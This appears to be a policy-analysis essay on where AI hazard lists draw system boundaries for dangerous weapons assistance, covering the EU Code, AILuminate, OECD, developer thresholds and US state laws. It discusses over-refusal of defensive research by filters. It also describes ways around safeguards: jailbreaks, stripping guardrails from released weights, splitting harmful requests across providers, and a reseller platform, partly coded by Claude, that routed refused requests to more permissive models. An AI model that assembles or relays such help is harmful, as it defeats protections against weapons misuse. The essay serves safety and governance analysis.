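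Canada's privacy law did not require OpenAI to report the account, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. The company therefore set its own threshold. In February it said it had made its criteria more flexible and would now refer such an account to police, even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. It also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. David Eby, the province's premier, responded that companies can't be trusted to set their own thresholds and called for a national standard.

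The shooter's second account also shows a limit of the control table. OpenAI was both developer and application builder, so it controlled access to ChatGPT, but banning her first account did not keep her out. The ban may even have made her harder to monitor, since OpenAI did not connect the two accounts until after the attack.

The parties are now disputing the system boundary in court. British Columbia's case focuses on OpenAI's failure to notify the police. OpenAI wants related lawsuits by victims and their families moved from California to British Columbia, and argues that the shooting also involves local police, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. Both descriptions can be accurate. OpenAI's description includes several other parties who might have prevented the deaths, but OpenAI still controlled whether it notified the police.

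Authorities have also struggled to obtain the conversations since the attack. The province's privacy commissioner first asked OpenAI for information in February and ordered the company to provide it in September, but OpenAI challenged the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). On 3 December, a US judge ordered that most of the conversations be released on 8 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The order withholds those about weapons and explosives while the parties work out how to submit them under seal.

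## Where published AI hazard lists draw the line

Developers, builders and suppliers might consult a published list of AI hazards to find out which states to prevent. Several lists cover dangerous technical assistance, often under the label CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Each has a system boundary, usually unstated, which readers have to infer from the entries.

### The EU Code of Practice

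Developers of general-purpose models can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, and the signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only models with "systemic risk". The drafting chairs said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under that chapter, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

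Samwald, Bengio and colleagues limit their chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to models and exclude AI systems. In the same paragraph, however, they ask providers to consider the surrounding system as far as they can reasonably foresee it, including other software that may contain the model and the computing power available when it runs, because both can change how well the safeguards work.

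Their glossary widens the boundary further. One model can have many versions, which may differ in fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. When a provider assesses systemic risk, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk. These include the most advanced versions, any of those with few or no safeguards, and widely used ones. When a provider compares two models, "model" means a single version.

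Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share the same weights, so they would presumably count as one model in a risk assessment. If so, Anthropic could not rely on Fable's filters alone, because Mythos relaxes some of them. The definition seems to cover the application, since it mentions tools, but it also includes the version with the fewest safeguards, which makes the assessment close to one of the weights alone. This is useful for a provider estimating the most harm a model could do, but less helpful for deciding which layer of protection to improve.

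The chapter names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess. The first, CBRN, covers making it significantly easier for malicious actors to design, develop, acquire, release, distribute or use CBRN weapons. It therefore includes every step leading to L-1, even those where an attacker depends on suppliers.

An appendix lists 37 "systemic risk sources", factors that might lead to a systemic risk, alone or in combination. Samwald and colleagues group them into 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (a model's behavioural tendencies) and 13 other factors, which range from the security of the developer's infrastructure to the social environment. The table takes the sources most relevant to dangerous technical assistance and sorts them by system boundary instead.

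| Boundary | Risk sources in the Code | Hazards they bear on |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | CBRN capabilities; vulnerability to theft or leaks; poor infrastructure security; release strategy | W-1, W-2 |
| Model with its safeguards | Vulnerability to removal of guardrails | S-1, S-2 |
| Deployed application | Access to tools; level of human oversight; number of business users and end users; use that does not suit the model | A-1, A-2, A-3 |
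| Wider society | Number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors; vulnerability of the environment that the model might affect | T-1, T-2, T-3 |

One of these sources belongs in two rows because people can remove guardrails either by jailbreaking the model or by retraining a copy of its weights.

The appendix, which is explicitly non-exhaustive, has an entry for the number of users but none for whether anyone has vetted them. That omission matters because the open study app and the antidote laboratory's tool differ mainly in who uses them. The appendix also has no entry for legitimate work lost to refusals (L-2), although a recital encourages providers to reduce biosecurity risks without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities.

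The glossary is more precise about thieves. It defines a "non-state external threat" as an operation by attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and no initial access to the target. A reviewer can test a company's defences against that description, but has nothing comparable to test for "vulnerability of the specific environment".

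### AILuminate grades answers

MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, defines hazards more narrowly. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes its benchmark, which sends a chatbot prompts designed to draw out harmful answers in 12 hazard categories. The "Indiscriminate Weapons" category covers CBRN weapons and high-yield explosives. An answer may give information about these weapons, but it violates the standard if it enables, encourages or endorses their creation.

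Each entry describes an answer, so the boundary includes whatever produced that answer. If MLCommons tests a developer's own chatbot, the boundary contains roughly the model and its safeguards, and the category resembles S-1. If it tested the chemistry study assistant, the boundary would also contain the builder's instructions, documents and tools. A builder therefore can't assume that the grade of the model it rents applies to its own product.

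The guidance for graders separates common knowledge from help that goes beyond it. A chatbot may give general information that is too indirect to act on, but it may not enable dangerous activity by providing obscure or non-public information or by combining available information into a plan of action. The rule about combining information partly answers the objection that everything a chatbot knows is already online.

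The benchmark tests one prompt and one answer at a time, so it would miss a user who gathers help through a series of harmless-looking questions. Its prompts imitate malicious or vulnerable users who ask directly or know simple tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher, but who aren't experts at defeating safeguards. MLCommons has since drafted a jailbreak benchmark with the same categories, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that every model tested became less safe under jailbreaks.

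The official test contains 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 for each category. The top grade, "Excellent", requires fewer than 0.1% of answers to violate the standard. A chatbot with 11 violating answers would meet that requirement overall even if all 11 helped with weapons, though the separate grade for the weapons category would reveal the problem.

A chatbot that refused every prompt would also earn the top grade, because all the prompts are attempts to get harmful answers. The benchmark can therefore detect S-1 but not S-3.

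Ghosh and colleagues let the application affect some categories. Sexual content, for example, is a "contextual" hazard, which testers can leave out if it is harmless in a particular product. Indiscriminate weapons are not contextual, so the same standard applies to a public chatbot and a vetted laboratory's assistant. Using one standard makes grades easier to compare, but a toxicologist's tool might lose marks for detailed answers that its users need.

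According to the paper, the categories concern hazardous content, and the taxonomy as a whole "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm". A low grade shows that a chatbot gives answers it shouldn't, but not whether anyone could act on them.

### The OECD records events

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that sets widely used AI definitions, bases its definition of an AI hazard on events in the world. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines a hazard as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of AI could plausibly lead to an incident. An incident involves actual harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights or damage to property, while a near miss counts as a hazard.

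Perset and Aranda add that hazards can include elements of a system's design, training and operating context, not simply AI models. An OECD hazard could therefore in principle arise at any of the four boundaries, but in practice the OECD applies the definition to news reports. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models classify about 1,000 AI-related events a day as incidents, hazards or unrelated, and discard nearly all of them. The label then depends on the individual articles. For example, an event first classified as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe a hazard.

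Anthropic's announcement about the scientists it blocked in September 2026 would fit this definition. The monitor would not include a filter failure that nobody noticed overnight, or W-1 in a model that no journalist had written about. An engineer needs the hazard list before there is anything to report, so the monitor is better suited to following trends. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) groups the monitor's reports into 14 themes.

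The word "plausibly" in the OECD definition also doesn't specify what environment to assume. An STPA analyst has to assume the worst conditions that could reasonably occur, while someone applying the OECD definition may assume more typical ones. Two readers can disagree about whether the same chatbot conversation was a hazard if one assumes that suppliers screen their orders and the other assumes that they don't.

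Ghosh and colleagues say that AILuminate follows the OECD's definitions, and they describe hazards as potential sources of harm, which is close to Guide 51's wording. But AILuminate and the OECD's monitor record different things. When a chatbot gives a dangerous answer during a benchmark run, AILuminate counts a violation, but the OECD's monitor would probably have no event to record because nobody outside the test received the answer.

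### Developers' capability thresholds

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks built around capability thresholds. Each threshold describes an ability, and the developer decides in advance how to respond if a model reaches that threshold.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February, and the policy reached version 3.4 in July. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the rewrite committed the company to keeping at least its ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do. OpenAI's "High" level, against which it tested gpt-oss, is another such threshold. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The biosecurity levels in its 2024 framework concerned models that would let non-experts easily develop known threats or experts develop new ones.

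These thresholds describe what a model can do, so their boundary is at the weights and they are close to W-1. Developers usually respond further out, with filters, account monitoring and vetting, or with better security for the weights. Anthropic's policy also requires Risk Reports covering all its deployed models, which extends the analysis to the service.

A developer can change a threshold without changing any model. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to better match the threat it was concerned about. The revision may well be an improvement, but it could move a model near the threshold from one side to the other. By contrast, whether that model meets the description in W-1 depends only on what people can get it to do.

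Developers can also narrow the environment they consider. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard, which had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. A sophisticated insider could still steal the weights and cause W-2. Because Anthropic published the exclusion, reviewers could at least challenge it.

### Are thresholds hazards?

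McDermid and colleagues argue that capability thresholds are neither hazards nor failure modes in the usual engineering sense. They are criticizing Google DeepMind's 2024 list, which also covered autonomy, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. For them, a hazard is a situation that could lead to harm, such as a syringe pump set to the wrong dosage rate, and engineers can judge it only in the setting where people use the system. They point out that a model able to run extra copies of itself might use them to make pictures of cats or to search for signs of cancer.

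They suggest treating the thresholds as "particular risks". In aviation, this term covers failures with far-reaching effects, such as an engine that breaks apart and cuts power, fuel and hydraulic lines. They also call the ability to speed up AI research a possible common cause, because it could increase all the other risks.

Their objection is convincing for autonomy and AI research, because both abilities have many harmless uses. It is weaker for biosecurity. Few products need the ability in W-1, so an analyst can list it as a hazard without knowing the setting. The comparison with an engine is also loose, because the engine has failed and the model may not have failed.

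A better reason to distinguish thresholds from hazards is that developers may cross thresholds deliberately. A hazard is a state to prevent, whereas a developer whose model reaches a threshold may still release it after adding protections. Anthropic released the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 this way, although W-1 still held for the weights. The release made sense only at a wider boundary that included filters and vetting, which could stop the model's help from reaching an attacker.

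McDermid and colleagues find a similar ambiguity in the word "incident". One of the controls Google DeepMind proposed in 2024 was a safety case showing that incidents would stay below a set level. If an incident means an attack, any number above zero seems highly undesirable. McDermid and colleagues suggest that the target would make more sense if an incident meant that a safeguard had been triggered, since several safeguards would then have to fail before anyone was hurt. Under the OECD's definition, an incident always involves actual harm. Two organisations could therefore report very different numbers of incidents for the same service.

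Sorted by boundary, the lists compare as follows:

| List | What an entry describes | Boundary for dangerous technical assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' thresholds | An ability of the model | Model weights |
| AILuminate | A chatbot's answer | Model with its safeguards, or the application if testers use the finished product |
| OECD monitor | A reported event | Wider society |
| EU Code's risk sources | A factor that may contribute to a risk | All four |

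### When nobody defines the model

Google DeepMind's safety case about scheming, which was of limited use to the fictional RobotCorp, also shows what can go wrong when the system boundary is missing. The company argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months and published their findings in April 2026 as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They included help with producing bioweapons among the severe harms they considered possible, although the case was not about weapons help.

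The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, long-term memory, guardrails and supporting software. The environment was also unclear, because the case covered "internal deployment", which might have meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android, Search and Gmail.

Suppose a developer similarly claimed that "the model cannot give a novice working help toward a weapon." If "model" means the language model alone, the claim offers some reassurance about a stolen copy, but it doesn't cover help that the study assistant might assemble from its library and tools (A-2). If "model" includes the guardrails, the claim supports the safety of the hosted service, but W-1 could still hold for the weights.

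Either misunderstanding could lead to a bad decision. A builder might rely on a test that included no documents when deciding to connect the model to a library of laboratory manuals. A security team might protect the weights too lightly because the service refuses dangerous requests.

The reviewers also questioned Google DeepMind's premise that a scheming model would need situational awareness and the stealth of the most capable humans to cause severe harm. They cited two accidents that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. Both caused harm because the software had access to a privileged system and ordinary controls failed.

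These were honest mistakes, so they don't show that a scheming model could go unnoticed for long. But a harmful change might have to pass review only once. Access and review are part of the deployment, and an argument about the language model's abilities can easily leave them out.

The reviewers recommend that developers supply separate descriptions of the system and its environment, and mention the control diagrams in the *STPA Handbook* as one way to describe the environment. They were also unsure whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it purely as research. The missing boundary would matter much less if the case were only research, but readers can't rely on its conclusion for a real deployment without knowing what was deployed.

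### When a mixed list works and when it fails

Mixing boundaries in the EU Code's list of risk sources helps with brainstorming, which a defender could say is the list's purpose. Samwald and colleagues offer the sources as potential ones, to help providers identify risks. An analyst who starts with only the weights may never think about documents or suppliers, but one who reads "access to tools" next to "CBRN capabilities" might discover A-2.

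Besides a list, the Code requires the provider to develop scenarios for each risk, analyse them and decide whether the risk is acceptable. The provider must also describe how it allocates responsibility for this work. It can act directly on some sources of risk, for example by improving security against theft. It can also estimate how vulnerable society is and take more care over release, but it can't make DNA suppliers check their orders.

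A mixed list fails when someone must be answerable for each item. For example, the developer and builder of the study assistant might use the Code's 37 sources as a shared checklist. The developer could tick "access to tools" because it has warned builders about the danger, and the builder could tick it because the model passed the developer's tests. Every item would then be ticked, even though nobody had tested the model with the assistant's library.

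To avoid this, the parties have to turn each item into either a hazard that one of them can prevent or an assumption that one of them will check.

| Risk source in the Code | Restated for the study assistant | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability to theft or leaks | Hazard: an unauthorised person obtains a copy of the weights | Model developer |
| Access to tools | Hazard: the assistant combines an answer with a manual to give working help | Application builder |
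| Capacity of malicious actors | Assumption: attackers are novices with little money | Model developer, which checks it against evidence from authorities |
| Vulnerability of the affected environment | Hazard: a supplier fills a dangerous order without screening it | Supplier |

Some items need to be split first. "Level of human oversight" could refer to the developer's staff who review flagged accounts, the builder's employee who reads alerts about students, or both. Each company needs its own entry describing what its reviewers will see and what they can stop.

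## Harms that no boundary contains

Some forms of dangerous technical assistance are missing from all four hazard lists because no party controls the state that leads to the loss, because each party's part is acceptable taken alone, or because nobody listed the loss. In theory, the rule for restating hazards produces at least one hazard at every boundary for each possible loss, if the analyst has listed every relevant variable and allowed every environment.

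| Form of the harm | Closest entry | Why the entry misses it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help assembled from several providers' models | S-1, A-2 | No single service gives working help, and no application combines the parts | Each part is acceptable |
| Released weights that strangers have altered | W-2 | The developer could have withheld the weights but can't recall them | No party has control |
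| Ordinary teaching that later serves an attack | A-1 | A lesson is not working help toward a weapon when the student receives it | Each part is acceptable |
| Help the person could have had elsewhere | W-1, S-1 | Both entries cover it, but a developer that counts only uplift removes it | Each part is acceptable |
| Refused defensive work | S-3 | The entry exists only if the analyst listed L-2 | Nobody listed the loss |

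T-1 could eventually cover the first four, but only once someone intends an attack and also has the materials.

### Help from several providers

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt found that combining models made several kinds of misuse succeed far more often than using any single model, even when each model seemed safe by itself. None of their tasks concerned weapons.

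*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) includes a formal definition of this kind of harm for requests to a single service. Let *q*₁ to *q*ₙ be the requests and *h* a harmful purpose. Then:

*q*₁ ∪ … ∪ *q*ₙ ⊨ *h*, but *q*ᵢ ⊭ *h* for every *i*

The requests together are enough to achieve the purpose, but no single request is. If the requests go to different companies, each company sees only some of them. Even a perfect monitor at each company might then find nothing to block.

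S-1 does not apply because no service has given working help, and A-2 does not apply because the person combines the answers outside any application. If an analyst listed every harmless part as a hazard, on the worst-case assumption that other companies supply the rest, that entry would include most of the chemistry that the study assistant is meant to teach. The analyst would have to strike it out, like "aircraft in flight".

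Newer research examines requests spread over separate conversations. *Magnet* (2026) reports experiments in which all the parts of a task went to one model family. It suggests that splitting the parts among several families would probably succeed more often, and recommends monitoring users across providers. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is, because measuring that would require private records. Neither study measures the help a user could get by combining answers from different companies' models.

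There is some evidence that people turn to a second provider when the first refuses. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic's filter blocked the request in May 2026, which led investigators to a reseller platform that served dozens of life scientists. When Claude would refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. The case differs from help assembled out of harmless parts, because the platform passed on the same requests that Anthropic wanted to block.

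One procurement case comes close to being a harm that no boundary contains. A user in Russia asked Claude for help with price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches, probably for government and defence customers. Anthropic found each request mundane by itself, but it received all of them, so its investigators could eventually see the pattern.

### Copies with no responsible holder

Suppose a developer tests its weights thoroughly, finds no sign of W-1 and publishes them. A year later, someone trains a copy with a better method, another person alters the result, and a third posts it anonymously. If this version can guide a beginner to a weapon, W-1 describes it, but it is unclear whose list should contain the entry. The original developer can't change the copy, and the people who altered it may be impossible to identify. A website can delete its own copy but not anyone else's. This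 is the case in the control table where no party controls custody.

In a related case involving conventional weapons, a user in China was building electronic warfare software with Claude and also ran another model on an internal network. Anthropic banned the linked accounts, but a ban has no effect on a model that someone runs privately.

W-2 belongs on the developer's list because the developer had a decision to make before release. Once the copies are public, the entry describes a past decision, and no party can enforce the matching constraint that nobody should hold such a copy.

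### Teaching that later serves an attack

A student might use the study assistant for honest coursework for three years, then decide in the fourth to attack someone. The lessons would have made the attack easier, but the builder, the model developer and the student all behaved acceptably during the lessons. Good records would not have helped, because they would contain only ordinary questions.

Someone might learn from an AI system and later use that knowledge in an attack, but this possibility does not belong on the hazard list. Universities and textbook publishers face the same possibility, and nobody can prevent it without treating education as a hazard. Suppliers and police have a better chance of preventing the attack because they become involved after the person has formed a plan.

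The person who receives the help may also not intend harm. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. If a vetting scheme had asked these researchers about their purpose, most would have given honest, reassuring answers, so the scheme would also have needed to examine the institution.

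In two of Anthropic's cases, researchers studied venoms and toxins for largely therapeutic purposes, but the work could also have produced harmful compounds. The filter let most of it through because it is designed to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic concludes that trusted access schemes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities.

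### Help available elsewhere

W-1 and S-1 both cover help that a person could have found elsewhere, because neither mentions other sources. If the developer counts only uplift, such help disappears from the list. Counting only uplift is reasonable when one developer compares its model with a library, but not when several developers compare their models with each other.

Suppose five services each have an independent 50% chance of answering a dangerous question. A person who tries all five has about a 97% chance of getting an answer. If one service were removed, the chance would still be about 94%, so each developer could truthfully claim to add only three percentage points. The five claims add up to about 16 points, but removing all five services would lower the chance by 97 points, which leaves about 81 points that no developer's claim covers.

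These figures are invented, and real services are unlikely to fail independently. If all five always failed on the same questions, each developer could claim that its service added nothing, and no developer would count any of the 50-point effect.

One remedy is to compare every model with the sources that would exist without any AI. Each developer would then have to account for the 50 points that its own service provides. This method counts some of the harm several times, since the five figures add up to far more than 97, but it assigns every part of the harm to at least one developer.

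### Refused defensive work

If the analyst lists only L-1, S-3 disappears from every list, and refusing a toxicologist's question has no cost.

Anthropic designed Fable 5's biology filter with a safety margin, so it blocks some requests that are very likely harmless. If the list contains only L-1, a wider margin can only look better, but adding L-2 means the developer has to justify the width. Anthropic did consider the effect on harmless requests when it launched the model. It gives live vaccines as an example of the difficulty, because making them requires scientists to grow the pathogen the vaccine is meant to protect against.

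Refusals can also contribute to L-1. If a filter delays work on an antidote, hospitals may be less able to treat the victims of a later attack, which is hazard T-3. An analyst who traced T-3 back to its causes might find the refusal, but it would be easy to miss because delayed research may leave no dangerous answer to investigate or account to ban.

Complaints about refusals are also hard to interpret. The developer of the reseller platform had Claude write much of the code that sent requests to more permissive models, and described the task as reducing excessive refusals, which is how an honest laboratory might describe its own problem.

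### What California and New York exclude

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's activities will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things, such as giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical or biological weapon.

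New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate as the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), originally set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaces that term with California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the exclusions. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the amendment on 27 March, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

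| Limit in both laws | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| More than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident | An attack that injures 30 people, or several attacks of that size |
| A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Help from a model trained with less, however capable |
| "Expert-level assistance" with a weapon | Ordinary teaching, and probably harmless parts from several models |
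| No risk from information that is public in a substantially similar form | Help that a textbook or website already gives |
| No harm in combination with other software, unless the model materially contributed | Help in which a document library or another model supplied the important part |

A further exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government.

The exclusion for public information applies only if the information is accessible from "a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose model such as those behind chatbots). A developer therefore can't excuse its model on the grounds that a competitor's would have given the same answer, which prevents the problem with the five services. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a chatbot's answer that someone posts on a website. A plan that combines scattered public facts is also uncertain, because the facts may be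 public when the plan is not.

A good argument for this exclusion is that without it, developers might block textbook questions to reduce their legal risk, which would increase L-2. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the exclusion among the exemptions lawmakers added while revising the bill.

The exclusion for minor contributions affects help that comes from several sources, and neither law defines a material contribution. In a case of A-2 where a manual in the study assistant's library supplies the crucial details, the developer could argue that its model did not materially contribute. The builder would probably have no duties under either law, because it did not train the model. If another company's model counts as "other software", every developer could make the same argument when the help comes from several companies' models.

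New York's 2025 text also had a rule for cases where a person intervenes between the developer and the harm, as the attacker always does in the running example. The harm would count as a result of the developer's activities only if those activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The word "probable" would have made this test hard to meet. If one user in 100,000 plans an attack, an attack is foreseeable but hardly a probable consequence of answering any one user.

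The final law drops this rule but preserves a developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor may be responsible. A commentary in the New York Law Journal (2025) observed that developers could distinguish what they controlled from what third parties did. In the study assistant's case, the developer could blame the builder, and the builder could blame the student. The law doesn't guarantee that the developer's argument will succeed, and it leaves remedies under other laws intact.

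Altered copies fall outside the laws for a different reason. Removing a model's refusals takes far too little computing power to make someone a "frontier developer". The 2025 text transferred the developer's duties to anyone who received full intellectual property rights in a model, but people who download published weights do not normally receive those rights, and the final version has no such rule. Both laws do cover the original developer's decision to release a model, because they count publishing it for others to copy and modify as deployment.

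The reporting rules apply even later. California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and New York gives them 72 hours. Theft of the weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury. Dangerous help counts only after the catastrophic risk has caused harm, so a developer that found an S-1 failure in its records before any attack would not have to report it on that ground. New York's 2025 text would have required developers to report theft, or a critical failure of the safeguards, if it demonstrated an increased risk, but most of the duty now applies only after harm has occurred.

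### Does the widest boundary contain everything?

The wider society includes every provider, user and supplier, so one could argue that a boundary drawn around it contains all these harms by definition. This is a good argument for harmful help that someone assembles from several providers. No company can see all of that help, but an authority with access to several companies' records might, and the state could then observe it and possibly control it.

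The answer is weaker for altered copies because, although they lie inside the boundary, none of the five parties controls who holds them. Listing the copies still shows suppliers and health services that they can no longer rely on the earlier safeguards, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for removing them.

Widening the boundary does not help an analysis capture the harm from refused defensive work, because it adds parties and states but no losses. An analysis of all of society that starts only with L-1 will omit S-3, just as an analysis of one chatbot does.

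### Sharing warnings between companies

AI companies already exchange some warnings. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement that the industry group's members signed in March 2025. The participants are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share information about weaknesses in models, threats to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use this information only for specified safety and security purposes.

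The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which helped them improve their safeguards. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance on dual-use biology questions. The Forum does not say how many users the shared warnings helped identify.

The agreement fits jailbreaks better than cases where someone assembles harmful help from harmless answers. In the agreement, "threats" are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, and someone who asks each company an acceptable question does neither. The participants don't include Moonshot AI or DeepSeek, whose open-weight models people can run without a provider. The Forum plans to invite other leading developers and is still exploring how to share information with governments.

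Anthropic's reseller case gives some evidence of how well warnings work. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts, helped partners take down the relay networks, and shared its findings with the affected AI companies and with governments. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks it was continuing development through subscriptions under new identities. The warning may have helped the other companies, but it didn't keep the operator out. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* identifies the same weakness in monitoring, which has gaps when identities are divided among accounts and providers.

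More sharing would also affect honest researchers. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity it associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. If companies circulated a warning about every such project and each recipient issued a ban, they would interrupt a few worrying projects but cause a good deal of L-2. They could reduce this loss by sharing the reason for each warning and letting recipients investigate before acting.

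### An authority for the remaining items

A public body could keep a list of the harms that no company's hazard list contains. It could not control all of them, but it could record who might notice each one and what someone could still do about it.

| Item | Who might notice | What somebody could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Help assembled across providers | Companies that compare warnings | Alert investigators |
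| Altered copies | Government testers who examine public models | Strengthen checks on materials |
| Teaching that later serves an attack | A supplier that receives a suspicious order | Investigate the order |
| Help available from many services | A tester who tries all the services together | Set a joint limit for their developers |
| Refused defensive work | Researchers whose requests failed | Arrange access or correct the filter |

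Two state offices come closest to this role. California's Office of Emergency Services collects incident reports and will produce a yearly summary, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. New York's law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can pass reports to other agencies. From 2028 the office must publish an annual report with any changes it recommends to the law, and it may consider further reporting requirements. It could use these powers to ask about near misses, which the present definition mostly leaves out.

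Others want more, including Hersman (2026), who argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* for an AI threat fusion center. In American security, a fusion center is usually an office where several agencies pool their information. Panjabi (2026) argues in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that governments need clear triggers for action before a crisis. For the remaining items, the trigger might be a government test showing that a public model can guide a novice, and the action might be to notify suppliers immediately.

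Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body could agree on a common way to measure help across several services, but it would have no authority over suppliers or people who run private copies.

None of these proposals automatically covers L-2. In New York, the public will be able to report critical safety incidents, but a toxicologist whose antidote research has stopped because of a filter will have no such incident to report.
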